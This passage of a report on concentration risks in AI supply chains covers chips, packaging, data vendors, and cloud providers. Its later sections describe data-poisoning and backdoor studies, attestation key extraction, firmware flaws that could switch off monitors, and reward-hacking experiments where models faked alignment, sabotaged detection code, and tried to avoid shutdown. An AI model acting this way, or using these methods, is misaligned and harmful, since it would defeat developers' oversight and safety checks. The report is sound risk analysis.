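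The handover was gradual, though, and SK Hynix kept making older HBM throughout. A sudden halt would be much harder to absorb because all three suppliers are effectively sold out, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. If SK Hynix stopped and the other two had nothing to spare, the world would lose about half of its HBM supply until they could expand. The main new memory plants will not start production until 2028, according to an analyst quoted by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元* (2026).

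Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC's version, called CoWoS, is the standard for AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes CoWoS capacity as "essentially controlled by TSMC". In GTR's *Highly concentrated trade flows pose growing risks to AI supply chain*, Theo Smid, an economist at the credit insurer Atradius, puts TSMC's share of advanced packaging at roughly 90 per cent. Akimitsu's score of 8,100 for advanced packaging equals the square of a single company's 90 per cent share (90² = 8,100).

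If this packaging capacity fell, AI companies could take over little from other customers, because hardly anyone else uses it. Epoch AI estimated that the four large designers used over 90 per cent of CoWoS capacity in 2025, though its later explorer gives 80 to 85 per cent. On either figure, losing a fifth of the capacity would reduce AI chip production almost at once.

The time TSMC took to expand gives some idea of how long it would take to replace its packaging capacity. TSMC doesn't publish that capacity, but outside estimates used by Epoch AI suggest it grew from about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 two years later. Zeng reports that TSMC now aims for 125,000. A rival with less experience would probably need more than two years to build what TSMC has today. SemiMedia reports that two packaging specialists, ASE and SPIL, have already taken overflow orders for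 AI chips. Both are based in Taiwan, so they would help if TSMC's lines failed but not if the island were cut off.

Smid calls packaging the tightest constraint, while Epoch AI argues that memory replaced it during 2025. Epoch AI is probably the better guide because it uses quarterly estimates of supply and use. However, its quarterly figures are much less certain than its annual ones.

### Specialised materials

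Chip factories also need very pure gases, light-sensitive chemicals and films that few companies make. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, makes nearly all of the insulating film in the boards on which high-performance processors sit. China produces about 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, but manufacturers use it mostly in power and radio chips, not AI processors.

*Semiconductors in 2026* (Moody's, 2026) says that small companies with little spare capacity make many of these inputs, and that approving a substitute can take months. Moody's sells supplier monitoring, so it has an interest in stressing the danger, but the delay is plausible because a factory has to check that a new chemical doesn't spoil wafers that go through hundreds of steps.

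Most lists of chokepoints leave out such suppliers because they are small. A missing chemical can stop a production line as surely as a missing EUV machine, and can do so within weeks because the factory uses the chemical up. The factory's stock protects it from a shortage, but companies seldom publish how much they hold.

### What past disruptions cost

The dispute over Nexperia, the Chinese-owned chipmaker, involved some of the cheapest chips on the market, but carmakers kept little stock, and one missing part worth a few cents can hold up a whole car. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plants in early October 2025 and began granting exemptions about a month later. By then, Smid told GTR, European carmakers were within weeks of stopping production. Honda cut production in North America and estimated that the shortage would reduce its operating profit for the year by about 150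 billion yen (roughly $1 billion).

Earthquakes have done TSMC less damage than its location might suggest. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, Taiwan's strongest in 25 years, TSMC said it had recovered more than 70 per cent of its factory equipment within ten hours. It put the loss after insurance at about NT$3 billion (some $90 million). That is about 0.1 per cent of its 2024 revenue, which Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026) gives as $90 billion. A smaller earthquake nearer to its southern factories in January 2025 cost about NT$5.3 billion.

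A bad batch of chemicals did more damage in early 2019, when TSMC used a light-sensitive chemical from a supplier that had treated one of the ingredients incorrectly. TSMC had to scrap a large number of wafers and cut its revenue forecast for the quarter by about $550 million. It found the fault because too many of the chips failed its tests. A defect that left the chips working normally would have been harder to notice.

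Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shut down two companies that together made about half of the world's chip-grade neon, a gas that some lithography lasers need. Prices soared, but large chipmakers kept working because they had reserves and had begun to look for other sources after a crisis in 2014. In this case and the earlier ones, a supplier's market share would have been a poor predictor of the damage.

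### What would happen if Taiwan stopped

None of these events shut down most of TSMC for months, so the cost of such a shutdown can only be estimated with models. Bloomberg Economics published the best-known one in January 2024. In its first scenario, China invades Taiwan and the United States joins a local war. In its second, China blockades the island. Counting the effects of lost chips, disrupted shipping, sanctions and tariffs, and falling financial markets, the economists estimated that the war would cost about $10 trillion, or 10 per cent of world output, and the blockade about 5 per cent.

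These estimates cover more than the loss of TSMC. Much of the damage in the war scenario comes from the break in trade with China, and the estimate would be lower if the fighting stayed short or major economies kept trading with both sides. The model measures output in the whole economy and gives no figure for AI computing.

Production times give a rough estimate of how a stoppage would affect the supply of AI chips. Epoch AI puts fabrication of the processor about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging about 8 weeks before. If packaging in Taiwan stopped for three months, chips that were already packaged would keep shipping for about 8 weeks. Shipments would then nearly stop for three months and recover about 8 weeks after packaging resumed. This assumes that no equipment or half-finished chips were damaged, which would be optimistic in a war.

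The main effect of a long halt would be less computing power in the future. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025. If chip production doubled every year and old chips kept running, next year's chips would provide as much computing power as all earlier chips combined. A year without production would therefore leave the world with half the computing power it would otherwise have had.

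### How far new plants have changed this

By late 2026, new plants had moved some production out of Taiwan but had not reduced dependence on TSMC. The company's share of contract chipmaking rose from 64.4 per cent in 2024 to 69.9 per cent in 2025, according to Evertiq, and has risen further since. Part of the increase came from higher prices and the boom in AI chips, which few other companies can make.

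TSMC's first factory in Arizona began volume production on a 4 nm process in late 2024, and a year later it made its first wafer of NVIDIA's Blackwell processors. Those wafers still needed packaging in Taiwan. Maruccia reports that TSMC plans to start 3 nm production in Arizona in 2027 and to convert a plant in Japan to 2 nm for the same year. Amkor, a packaging company, is building a large plant in Arizona but doesn't expect to start production there until 2028.

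Until packaging plants also open in the United States, the American fabrication plants will be of limited value, because their processors have to cross the Pacific to be packaged and a blockade of Taiwan would strand them. A complete American supply chain run by TSMC would protect against an earthquake or blockade in Taiwan, but not against a bad process change that TSMC introduced at all its factories. Only Intel and Samsung could protect against that, and neither yet makes leading AI processors on TSMC's scale.

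### Flaws and tampering in chips

Chipmakers could affect safety more directly by supplying faulty or sabotaged chips. A flaw in a processor or its firmware (the low-level software stored in a device) could let someone copy model weights, switch off a monitor or fake a security check. To catch this risk, the coarse screen described earlier would also need to cover whether a supplier could change what a chip or its firmware does without the developer noticing. NVIDIA, TSMC and the companies that build servers probably could.

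Accidental faults are common. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 NVIDIA processors, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. Meta attributed about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. Most such faults stop the job, so engineers notice them. In six cases, however, a chip returned wrong results without reporting an error, and there may have been others that Meta did not detect. Random errors of this kind might make a model somewhat worse, but they are very unlikely to produce a specific harmful behaviour.

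Attackers can sometimes exploit an accidental weakness. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto caused memory errors in an NVIDIA workstation graphics card with error correction switched off. By changing a single bit, they reduced an image-recognition model's accuracy from 80 per cent to below 1 per cent, though such a large drop is easy to notice. The attack failed on the one data-centre chip they tested, an older one with HBM.

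In the same year, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University reported a result that is more worrying for weight theft. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they extracted the secret keys that Intel server processors use for attestation, the signed proof of what software a machine has loaded. They could then fake the proof, including for NVIDIA processors attached to such a server. The attack requires physical access to the machine, but a dishonest employee at a cloud provider would have that, and attestation is meant to protect against such people.

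Deliberate sabotage during manufacture is possible in principle. In 2016, researchers at the University of Michigan built a working processor with a tiny hidden circuit that gave an ordinary program full control after an unlikely series of commands. Normal tests would almost certainly not have triggered it. A team from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy later found 37 of 40 alterations to chips by comparing microscope images with the original designs. The three they missed were all on the most modern chip tested, which was made on a 28 nm process. AI processors have much smaller features. The method also destroys each chip it examines, so it can check only samples.

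In June 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned that attackers were exploiting an apparently accidental flaw in firmware from AMI, which several manufacturers use in the small controllers that manage servers remotely. Anyone who takes over such a controller can restart the server or replace its software. However, nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a foundry planting a hidden circuit in a commercial processor. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2018 that Chinese agents had added spy chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon all denied the report, and nobody has publicly produced such a chip.

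The lack of confirmed cases is only moderately reassuring, since a well-made hidden circuit would be hard to find and governments might keep a discovery secret. But a saboteur would need access to the design or the factory and would have to wait months for the chips to arrive. Stealing a password or exploiting a known firmware flaw is usually easier. A developer therefore seems better off starting with firmware than with the silicon. It can check firmware signatures, install fixes promptly and watch for large transfers of data out of its servers. It can also run the same calculation on different makers' chips and compare the results, although that would not reveal a hidden circuit that had not yet been triggered.

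### China's allegations about NVIDIA

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a processor NVIDIA had designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The regulator said American experts had described mature technology for tracking NVIDIA's chips and shutting them down remotely. At the time, some members of the US Congress wanted to require location checks in exported chips.

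NVIDIA denied that its chips contained any backdoor for remote access or control. A few days later, its chief security officer added that they had no "kill switches" either and never should, because hackers could exploit them. The regulator published no technical evidence, and independent researchers have not reported finding a backdoor in the H20.

China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips, and NVIDIA wanted to keep selling there. NVIDIA's denial is credible partly because a discovered backdoor would ruin its business in many countries. Still, the design is secret, so customers cannot verify the denial by reading it and, like AI developers anywhere, have to take the chipmaker's word. If a widely used NVIDIA design did contain a backdoor or an honest mistake, the same flaw would reach most of the leading developers at once, because they depend on the same company.

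### Could a shortage make AI less safe?

A chip shortage could affect safety indirectly if developers cut safety work, such as testing, by a larger proportion than their other work. Having less computing does not by itself make a model more dangerous. If a developer uses 5 per cent of its computing for safety work and keeps that share when its total falls by a fifth, safety work falls by a fifth, but so does the computing available to train more capable models.

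A chip shortage could lead AI developers to give safety research less computing power, because it brings in less immediate revenue than serving customers. In 2024, Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to a team working on how to control highly capable AI, then repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors. This is consistent with the argument, but it concerns one company, and managers might have made the same choice with plenty of chips. A shortage could also help safety by delaying more capable models and giving researchers more time with existing ones.

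According to Epoch AI, advanced wafers, packaging and HBM have all been in tight supply since 2023, and the severity of the shortage has varied. This variation should have let researchers test whether developers use a smaller share of their computing for safety when chips are scarcest, but developers publish very little of the quarterly data needed to check.

The other indirect argument is that dependence on a few factories makes international rivalry worse. If governments expect AI to bring military power, they may try to secure chips for themselves or deny them to others, and developers may then feel pressure to skip safety tests. Chinese customers have stockpiled memory. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped them about 7 million HBM stacks, worth some $1.4 billion, in December 2024 alone, as new US restrictions approached. But buying early is a normal response to an expected ban, and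 there is no evidence that the buyers or their American competitors tested their models less as a result.

Dependence on Taiwan's chip factories could discourage conflict, because China and the United States would both lose a lot if the factories closed. Others argue that the factories make the island more tempting to seize. No comparable event has occurred, so both arguments rest mainly on assumptions about what governments would do in a crisis.

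## What can go wrong at the companies that supply and label training data?

Data vendors supply or label the examples from which an AI model learns. Developers pay them to change how the model behaves, which a chipmaker would find hard to do. A vendor's mistakes can become the model's, and a saboteur on its staff could tamper with the model's behavior without breaking into the developer's systems.

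### What data vendors sell

The simplest product is a labelled example, such as a street photograph with the pedestrians outlined or a message marked as abusive. Workers also write sample answers for a chatbot to imitate.

Vendors sell preference ratings too. A worker reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, a common method puts the chance that a rater prefers A at

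1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being the one a rater prefers, and a lead of two points raises that chance to 88 per cent. The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, its roughly 40 contractors agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time. Random disagreement largely averages out over many ratings, but a bias that most raters share does not. If most raters like flattery, for example, the chatbot learns to flatter.

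As models have improved, developers have bought more work from specialists. A doctor or engineer writes a difficult problem with an answer or a marking guide. One such annotation could cost as much as $100, according to Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal, sources say* (2025).

The newest product is the training environment, a simulated workplace where a model learns by trial and reward. It might be a copy of an online shop's software, with a task such as refunding an order and a program that checks the result. The model attempts the task many times, and training makes the actions that earned a reward more likely. The checking program scores each attempt in place of a rater, so a mistake in its code can affect every attempt.

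### The main vendors and their customers

The customer lists below come from press reports and from what vendors have told investors. They combine different years and are certainly incomplete.

| Vendor | Developers reported as customers | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, xAI | Meta bought 49 per cent in 2025, and several rivals moved to leave |
| Surge AI | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta | Revenue reportedly above $1 billion in 2024 |
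| Mercor | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Suffered a breach in March 2026, after which Meta paused its work |
| Sama | OpenAI and Meta, formerly | In liquidation as of November 2026 |

Smaller competitors include Turing, Labelbox and Handshake. Nobody publishes reliable sales figures for the whole market, so there is no sound Herfindahl-Hirschman index for it. The press-based network map described earlier largely missed labelling companies. However, the customer lists show that the leading developers share vendors. Concentration may be higher within a speciality than across the whole market. Sherman asks, for instance, whether too few companies supply training data about cybersecurity.

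Vendors depend on developers at least as much. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that makers of foundation models (general-purpose models that others build on) provided about 91 per cent of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026. A vendor in that position could fail soon after losing two or three customers.

A supplier can also go out of business. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) describes a letter in which Sama told creditors that it was winding down. Its former customers can buy labels elsewhere, but if one of them later finds a fault in labels Sama supplied, there may be nobody left to explain who made them or under what instructions, unless the customer kept those records.

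### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025, Meta bought 49 per cent of Scale AI, then the best-known labelling company. The reported price was $14.3 billion (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup’s Meta deal*) or around $15 billion (Axios, 2025, *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake*). The shares carried no voting rights, but Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta to work on its most advanced models.

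Scale's other customers had often given it proprietary data and prototype products to guide its workers' labelling. According to Reuters, they feared that Meta would learn their research priorities. Google, the largest customer, had spent about $150 million in 2024, or about 17 per cent of Scale's $870 million revenue. It had planned to spend about $200 million in 2025, but now planned to leave and talked to several competitors that same week. Microsoft was also pulling back, and xAI was looking to leave.

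OpenAI's finance chief at first said the company would keep using Scale. Days later, a spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI was phasing it out. The spokesperson told Metz that the phase-out had begun before the deal, because OpenAI needed more expertise than Scale could offer, and that Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data. OpenAI's exit is therefore weak evidence that ownership mattered. Google's exit is stronger evidence, although Google too had been looking for more vendors for over a year.

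Customers seem to have switched from Scale easily. Labelling contracts let them leave quickly, and Handshake's chief executive said that demand had tripled overnight. He had a reason to exaggerate, but no developer is known to have delayed a model because it left Scale. Switching gave customers a new source of labels, but it could not protect the information they had already given Scale.

Nobody has shown that Meta obtained a competitor's secrets through the deal, and Scale said it was committed to protecting customer data. There is better evidence that Scale was careless. Business Insider reported that month that Scale kept confidential instructions for Google, Meta and xAI projects in online documents that anyone with the link could open, and in some cases edit. Most of what these documents could reveal was commercially sensitive, but editing them is a greater safety concern because a changed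 instruction could alter the work of every labeller who followed it.

### The breach at Mercor

Mercor hires doctors, lawyers, engineers and other specialists to write and judge training data. It has confirmed that an intruder got into its systems and copied data. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its contractors dated 25 June, says that the intruder had access between 24 and 30 March through malware in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library that connects applications to AI services.

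The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for only about 40 minutes, according to *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's two top executives, Dholakia and Jaff. But *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the code collected login credentials. Stolen credentials keep working after the malware is gone, which may be how the intruder still had access six days later. According to METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, LiteLLM believed that attackers had reached it through Trivy, a security scanner in its release process. Both tools are free, so a screen based on spending would have missed them.

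What the intruder took is less certain. In its letter, Mercor confirmed the theft of contractors' personal information. Lapsus$, a hacking and extortion gang, claimed to have up to four terabytes of data, including source code and database records. *Mercor Data Breach*, the law firm Hausfeld's page about the resulting litigation, cites a complaint that lists about 3 terabytes of video and identity checks, 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data, and 211 gigabytes of candidates' records. The complaint took these figures from public reports, so they do not independently confirm the gang's claim.

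For AI developers, the more important question is whether their own training data leaked. Nolan found unconfirmed reports that the stolen files might include customers' datasets and details of secret projects. A Meta spokesman told Bindley (2026) that the company had paused its work with Mercor and opened an investigation (*AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling*). According to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*, OpenAI was checking whether its training data had leaked but continued its Mercor projects, and said that the incident did not involve its users' data. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was investigating too (*Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk*, 2026). Google is also a customer, but there is no public evidence that its data leaked.

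Some of the information stolen from Mercor reportedly helped outsiders reach a restricted model, whereas a leak of this kind would normally be a commercial loss. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to about 40 companies because the model was good at finding security flaws. A small group in a private online forum gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the group guessed where the model was from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor. The group also needed a login, which SiliconANGLE (2026) says belonged to a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

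The account comes largely from one anonymous source, who supported it with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems. The group used the model but did not copy its weights, and reportedly did not use it for attacks. If the account is right, information from a data vendor removed one of two obstacles to accessing a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely.

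Public discussion of the breach has focused on what the intruder copied. Someone with several days' access to a data vendor might also change files, though nobody has reported that this happened. A developer that recorded hashes of its finished datasets before 24 March could rule out tampering with them by comparing the current files against those hashes.

Mercor kept growing after the breach. Bindley counted at least seven class-action lawsuits by late April, but the company's gross revenue in the first half of the year reached $614 million, 70 per cent more than in the whole of 2025. Dina (2026) reports in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that by July the company was discussing a $20 billion valuation, twice that of the previous October, and had bought another AI-training company. Mercor has since made plans to seek Chinese AI developers as customers, according to The Information's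 *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

### How much poisoned data does it take?

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, published in October 2025 by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, is the largest test of whether a data poisoner must control a certain percentage of the training data. Researchers once assumed so, which would make large models safer because they learn from more text.

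The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (another name for weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text, meant to make the models produce gibberish whenever a request contained a certain phrase. The attack was unreliable with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

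For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016 per cent of the training text. An attacker who needed 0.1 per cent would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in smaller experiments on fine-tuning, where the planted behaviour was obeying harmful requests.

Gibberish is a nuisance but not much of a danger, and the researchers chose it partly because it is easy to measure. The study does not show that 250 documents could plant a subtler behaviour in pretraining, such as writing insecure code. It also does not show that the pattern holds for today's much larger leading models, or that the gibberish would survive the safety training developers add later. The poisoned documents also did not have to get past a developer's filters.

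Other experiments tested whether planted behaviours survive later training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), a team that included some of the same researchers poisoned 0.1 per cent of the training text of models with up to 7 billion parameters. Three of the four behaviours survived, including a bias towards one product over another. The fourth, obeying harmful requests, did not. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that a model trained to write insecure code under certain conditions kept doing so after safety training. However, its researchers had trained the behaviour in directly with many examples, which most saboteurs could not arrange.

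These results make sabotage through a data vendor plausible. No AI developer has publicly confirmed finding a hidden behaviour that a vendor's employee planted, though a well-hidden one might go unnoticed.

### Poisoned preference ratings

A dishonest rater could corrupt a model by preferring the wrong answers, without writing anything harmful. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich tested whether poisoned ratings could make a chatbot obey harmful requests that contained a secret phrase. With models of up to 13 billion parameters, they had to corrupt about 5 per cent of the ratings for the behaviour to survive the whole training process.

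Newer work suggests that an attacker can succeed by corrupting a smaller share of the ratings. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation, which trains the chatbot on the ratings without a separate reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues found in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (2024) that corrupting 0.5 per cent of the ratings was enough under this method if the attacker chose the most influential ones. *PoisonBench* (2024) compared more than 20 models and found that larger ones were not reliably more resistant to poisoning.

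Suppose a dataset has 100,000 comparisons and each rater completes 100 a day. One rater would need 50 days to corrupt 5 per cent of the dataset and five days to corrupt 0.5 per cent. Raters usually cannot choose which comparisons they judge, so the 0.5 per cent figure is more realistic for someone who can edit the finished dataset. Giving each comparison to several raters would make it easier to outvote a lone saboteur, but it would multiply the cost and would not stop someone from editing the dataset afterwards.

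Ordinary users can also supply preference data. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), by researchers at MIT and elsewhere, showed in experiments that one user's votes on a model's answers could teach it false facts or insecure coding habits, which then affected other users. A developer that replaces a labelling company with user feedback may therefore still face the same risk, although the paper did not test a commercial chatbot.

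### Faulty rewards in training environments

A training environment can cause harm even if nobody sabotages it. If the program that checks the model's work has a loophole, the model may learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, it might make a failing program appear to pass its tests. This can produce a model that cheats at programming, and learning to cheat may also lead to worse behaviour elsewhere.

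In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's own training runs that were open to such cheating. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to cooperate with malicious requests and to pretend to share its developer's aims. When asked to help with a program for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases.

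Safety training based on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in many tasks where it acted on its own. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting worked better. The model kept cheating, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. The researchers chose tasks with known loopholes and taught the model about them beforehand, so the experiment shows that the effect can occur in realistic tasks but does not measure how often it does.

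A batch of bad examples might have a similar effect. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on about a thousand examples of harmless cheating, such as stuffing an essay with words that a grader rewards. Afterwards, the model sometimes expressed a wish for power and tried to avoid being shut down. A vendor could easily deliver a dataset of that size in one order.

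There is no public case of an outside vendor's environment causing such misbehaviour in a released model. The best-documented reward failure in a commercial product originated with the developer itself. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. It partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, which had weakened the rewards that kept flattery in check.

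The lack of a case proves little, because developers seldom publish the source of an environment or the faults they find in it. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people at environment vendors and AI developers for a report in January 2026, and found that reward hacking was among their main concerns. If several developers buy an environment with a loophole, it could affect all of their models. Before training on an environment, a developer could pay people to look for ways to cheat in it, and during training it could read a sample of the highest-scoring attempts. A loophole tends to be easier to notice than a planted phrase, because the model finds it and uses it repeatedly.

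### Web collections that many developers share

Much training text comes from Common Crawl, a small American non-profit, rather than from a vendor. Common Crawl has published copies of billions of web pages since 2008. Mozilla researcher Stefan Baack found in 2024 that at least 64 per cent of 47 language models from the previous five years had used its data. Filtered Common Crawl text made up 60 per cent of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Popular public datasets, such as Hugging Face's FineWeb, are filtered versions of the same collection, so two developers that use different datasets may still depend on the same pages.

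If Common Crawl closed, the largest developers could manage, because they have old copies and collect pages themselves. Universities and small companies would suffer more. Corrupted data is a greater worry for safety than closure, since anyone can put up a web page and Common Crawl does not try to judge what it collects. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that for about $60 an outsider could have taken control of about 40,000 images, or 0.01 per cent of the public dataset LAION-400M. They did not poison anything, and they warned the maintainers.

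In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a related dataset of links to over 5 billion images, included links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. Developers had already trained versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on parts of the dataset. LAION withdrew it and published a cleaned version the next year, but that did not change the trained models or the copies that others had downloaded.

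Developers that use the same pages filter them differently, so a poisoned page might reach one model and not another. But the filters often screen for similar things, such as duplicates and badly written text, so a well-written poisoned page would probably get past many of them.

### Pay, turnover and disturbing material

Sama employed the Kenyan workers who filtered traumatic text for ChatGPT. TIME reported in 2023 that they read 150 to 250 passages per nine-hour shift, some describing child abuse, murder and torture. In a lawsuit by people who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama, a doctor diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 of them. These moderators were not labelling training data, and claimants may be worse affected than their colleagues, but the material was similar.

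Highly educated workers have different complaints. Futurism's *Companies Just Learned a Brutal Lesson About Training AI* relays reports that Mercor's contractors worked very long shifts, often did not know whose model they were training, and could lose their contracts without warning. Some said the company dropped them from one project and then offered them another at a much lower hourly rate.

Experiments have found mixed effects of pay on the quality of work. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts found in 2009 that higher pay led workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to do more tasks but not to do them more accurately. Later experiments found that bonuses for accuracy helped when extra effort could improve the result, as in proofreading. These tasks were short and simple, so the results may not apply to a lawyer who spends a day writing one problem.

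The evidence on disturbing images is more encouraging. Das, Dang and Lease (2020) let people who checked images for harmful content keep them blurred and reveal only the parts they needed to see. This reduced the emotional strain without making the work slower or less accurate. Vendors could therefore protect workers in some jobs with little effect on their output, though the experiment was too brief to show how months of exposure affect accuracy. No published study seems to have measured how turnover affects the quality of AI training data, but some effect is likely because new workers need time to learn a client's instructions.

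Workers under pressure can also use a language model to do the job. In 2023, researchers at the Swiss university EPFL asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, and estimated that a language model had produced between 33 and 46 per cent of the summaries. The sample was small, but anyone paid by the piece has the same incentive to work faster. A developer that buys such data believes it is paying for human judgement, but is training its model on the output of another company's model, including its errors.

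The vendor's checks determine how much of this reaches the developer. In 2025, the business magazine Inc. reported, based on internal documents, that contributors had flooded a Scale AI project for Google with worthless answers in 2023 and 2024. Scale replied that it had removed the spam before delivering the data. Google could have tested that claim by having specialists redo a sample of the work it received.

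## How much depends on a few cloud providers and the software they share?

A data vendor can change what a model learns, but a cloud provider stores the finished model and runs it, often together with the program that monitors it. When a provider fails, customers usually lose service for a few hours. In worse cases, an intruder could copy the weights, or the monitor could stop while the model keeps running.

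### Who owns the computing

Three companies receive about 61 per cent of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure, which came to $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives these estimates from Synergy Research Group:

| Provider | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20% | 19% |
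| Google Cloud | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4% | 4% |
| SpaceX, which owns xAI | – | 3% |
| Anthropic, CoreWeave and Salesforce | – | 2% each |

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for the 2026 shares is about 0.14, below the US agencies' threshold of 0.18. But these shares are a poor guide to what AI developers depend on. AI services make up only about a third of the spending, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Synergy also counts Anthropic as a provider because other companies build on its platform. Yet Anthropic rents computers from the providers at the top of the table, so a customer that left Amazon for Anthropic's platform might still be using Amazon's machines.

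Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google holds around 25 per cent of the capacity sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China.

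Ownership figures don't show who uses the chips. Meta keeps most of its own, for example, while Microsoft rents many to OpenAI. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presented separate estimates of how much capacity five leading developers use. The developers' announcements show where they get it:

| Developer | Main sources of computing | Main chips |
|---|---|---|
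| OpenAI | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google | NVIDIA |
| Anthropic | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Amazon, Google, NVIDIA |
| Google | Its own data centres | Google |
| Meta | Its own data centres, with some rented from CoreWeave and Google | NVIDIA |
| xAI | Mostly its own data centres | NVIDIA |

Epoch AI found that OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on the five big owners. Each developer has contracts with several cloud providers, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply both.

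### Why several clouds may still have one weak point

In the fault tree described earlier, two clouds needed the same identity service. Real systems have similar weak points, and the developer may not know about them.

A developer that uses several clouds can still depend on a single region, which is a group of data centres in the same area. For example, it might run its models on three clouds but keep its only database of customer accounts in one region of one of them. If that region fails, nobody can log in to use the models still running on the other two clouds.

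An identity service can also depend on a company that the developer thought it had avoided. In June 2025, a fault in Google Cloud's permission-checking system disrupted services in many regions. Cloudflare, which protects websites and checks logins for its customers, stored some of its services' data with Google. For about two and a half hours, new logins that relied on Cloudflare's identity checks failed, even for customers that didn't use Google Cloud themselves.

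Chip type is another shared dependency. Google gets around three quarters of its capacity from chips it designs, while the other four big owners rely mainly on NVIDIA, according to Epoch AI. Those four hold roughly 46 per cent of the world's capacity. If a faulty update to NVIDIA's driver, the program a computer uses to control the chip, reached all four, a developer could not escape the fault by moving its work from one to another. Anthropic has more protection because it uses three kinds of chip, as long as it has already adapted and tested a model on each.

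Competing developers can also rely on the same software to handle traffic to their models. On 18 November 2025, ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both became unreachable for many users because a configuration file at Cloudflare, which handled incoming traffic for both, grew too large and crashed the program that reads it. The outage made neither model more dangerous, because the blocked requests never reached the models.

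### The AWS failure of October 2025

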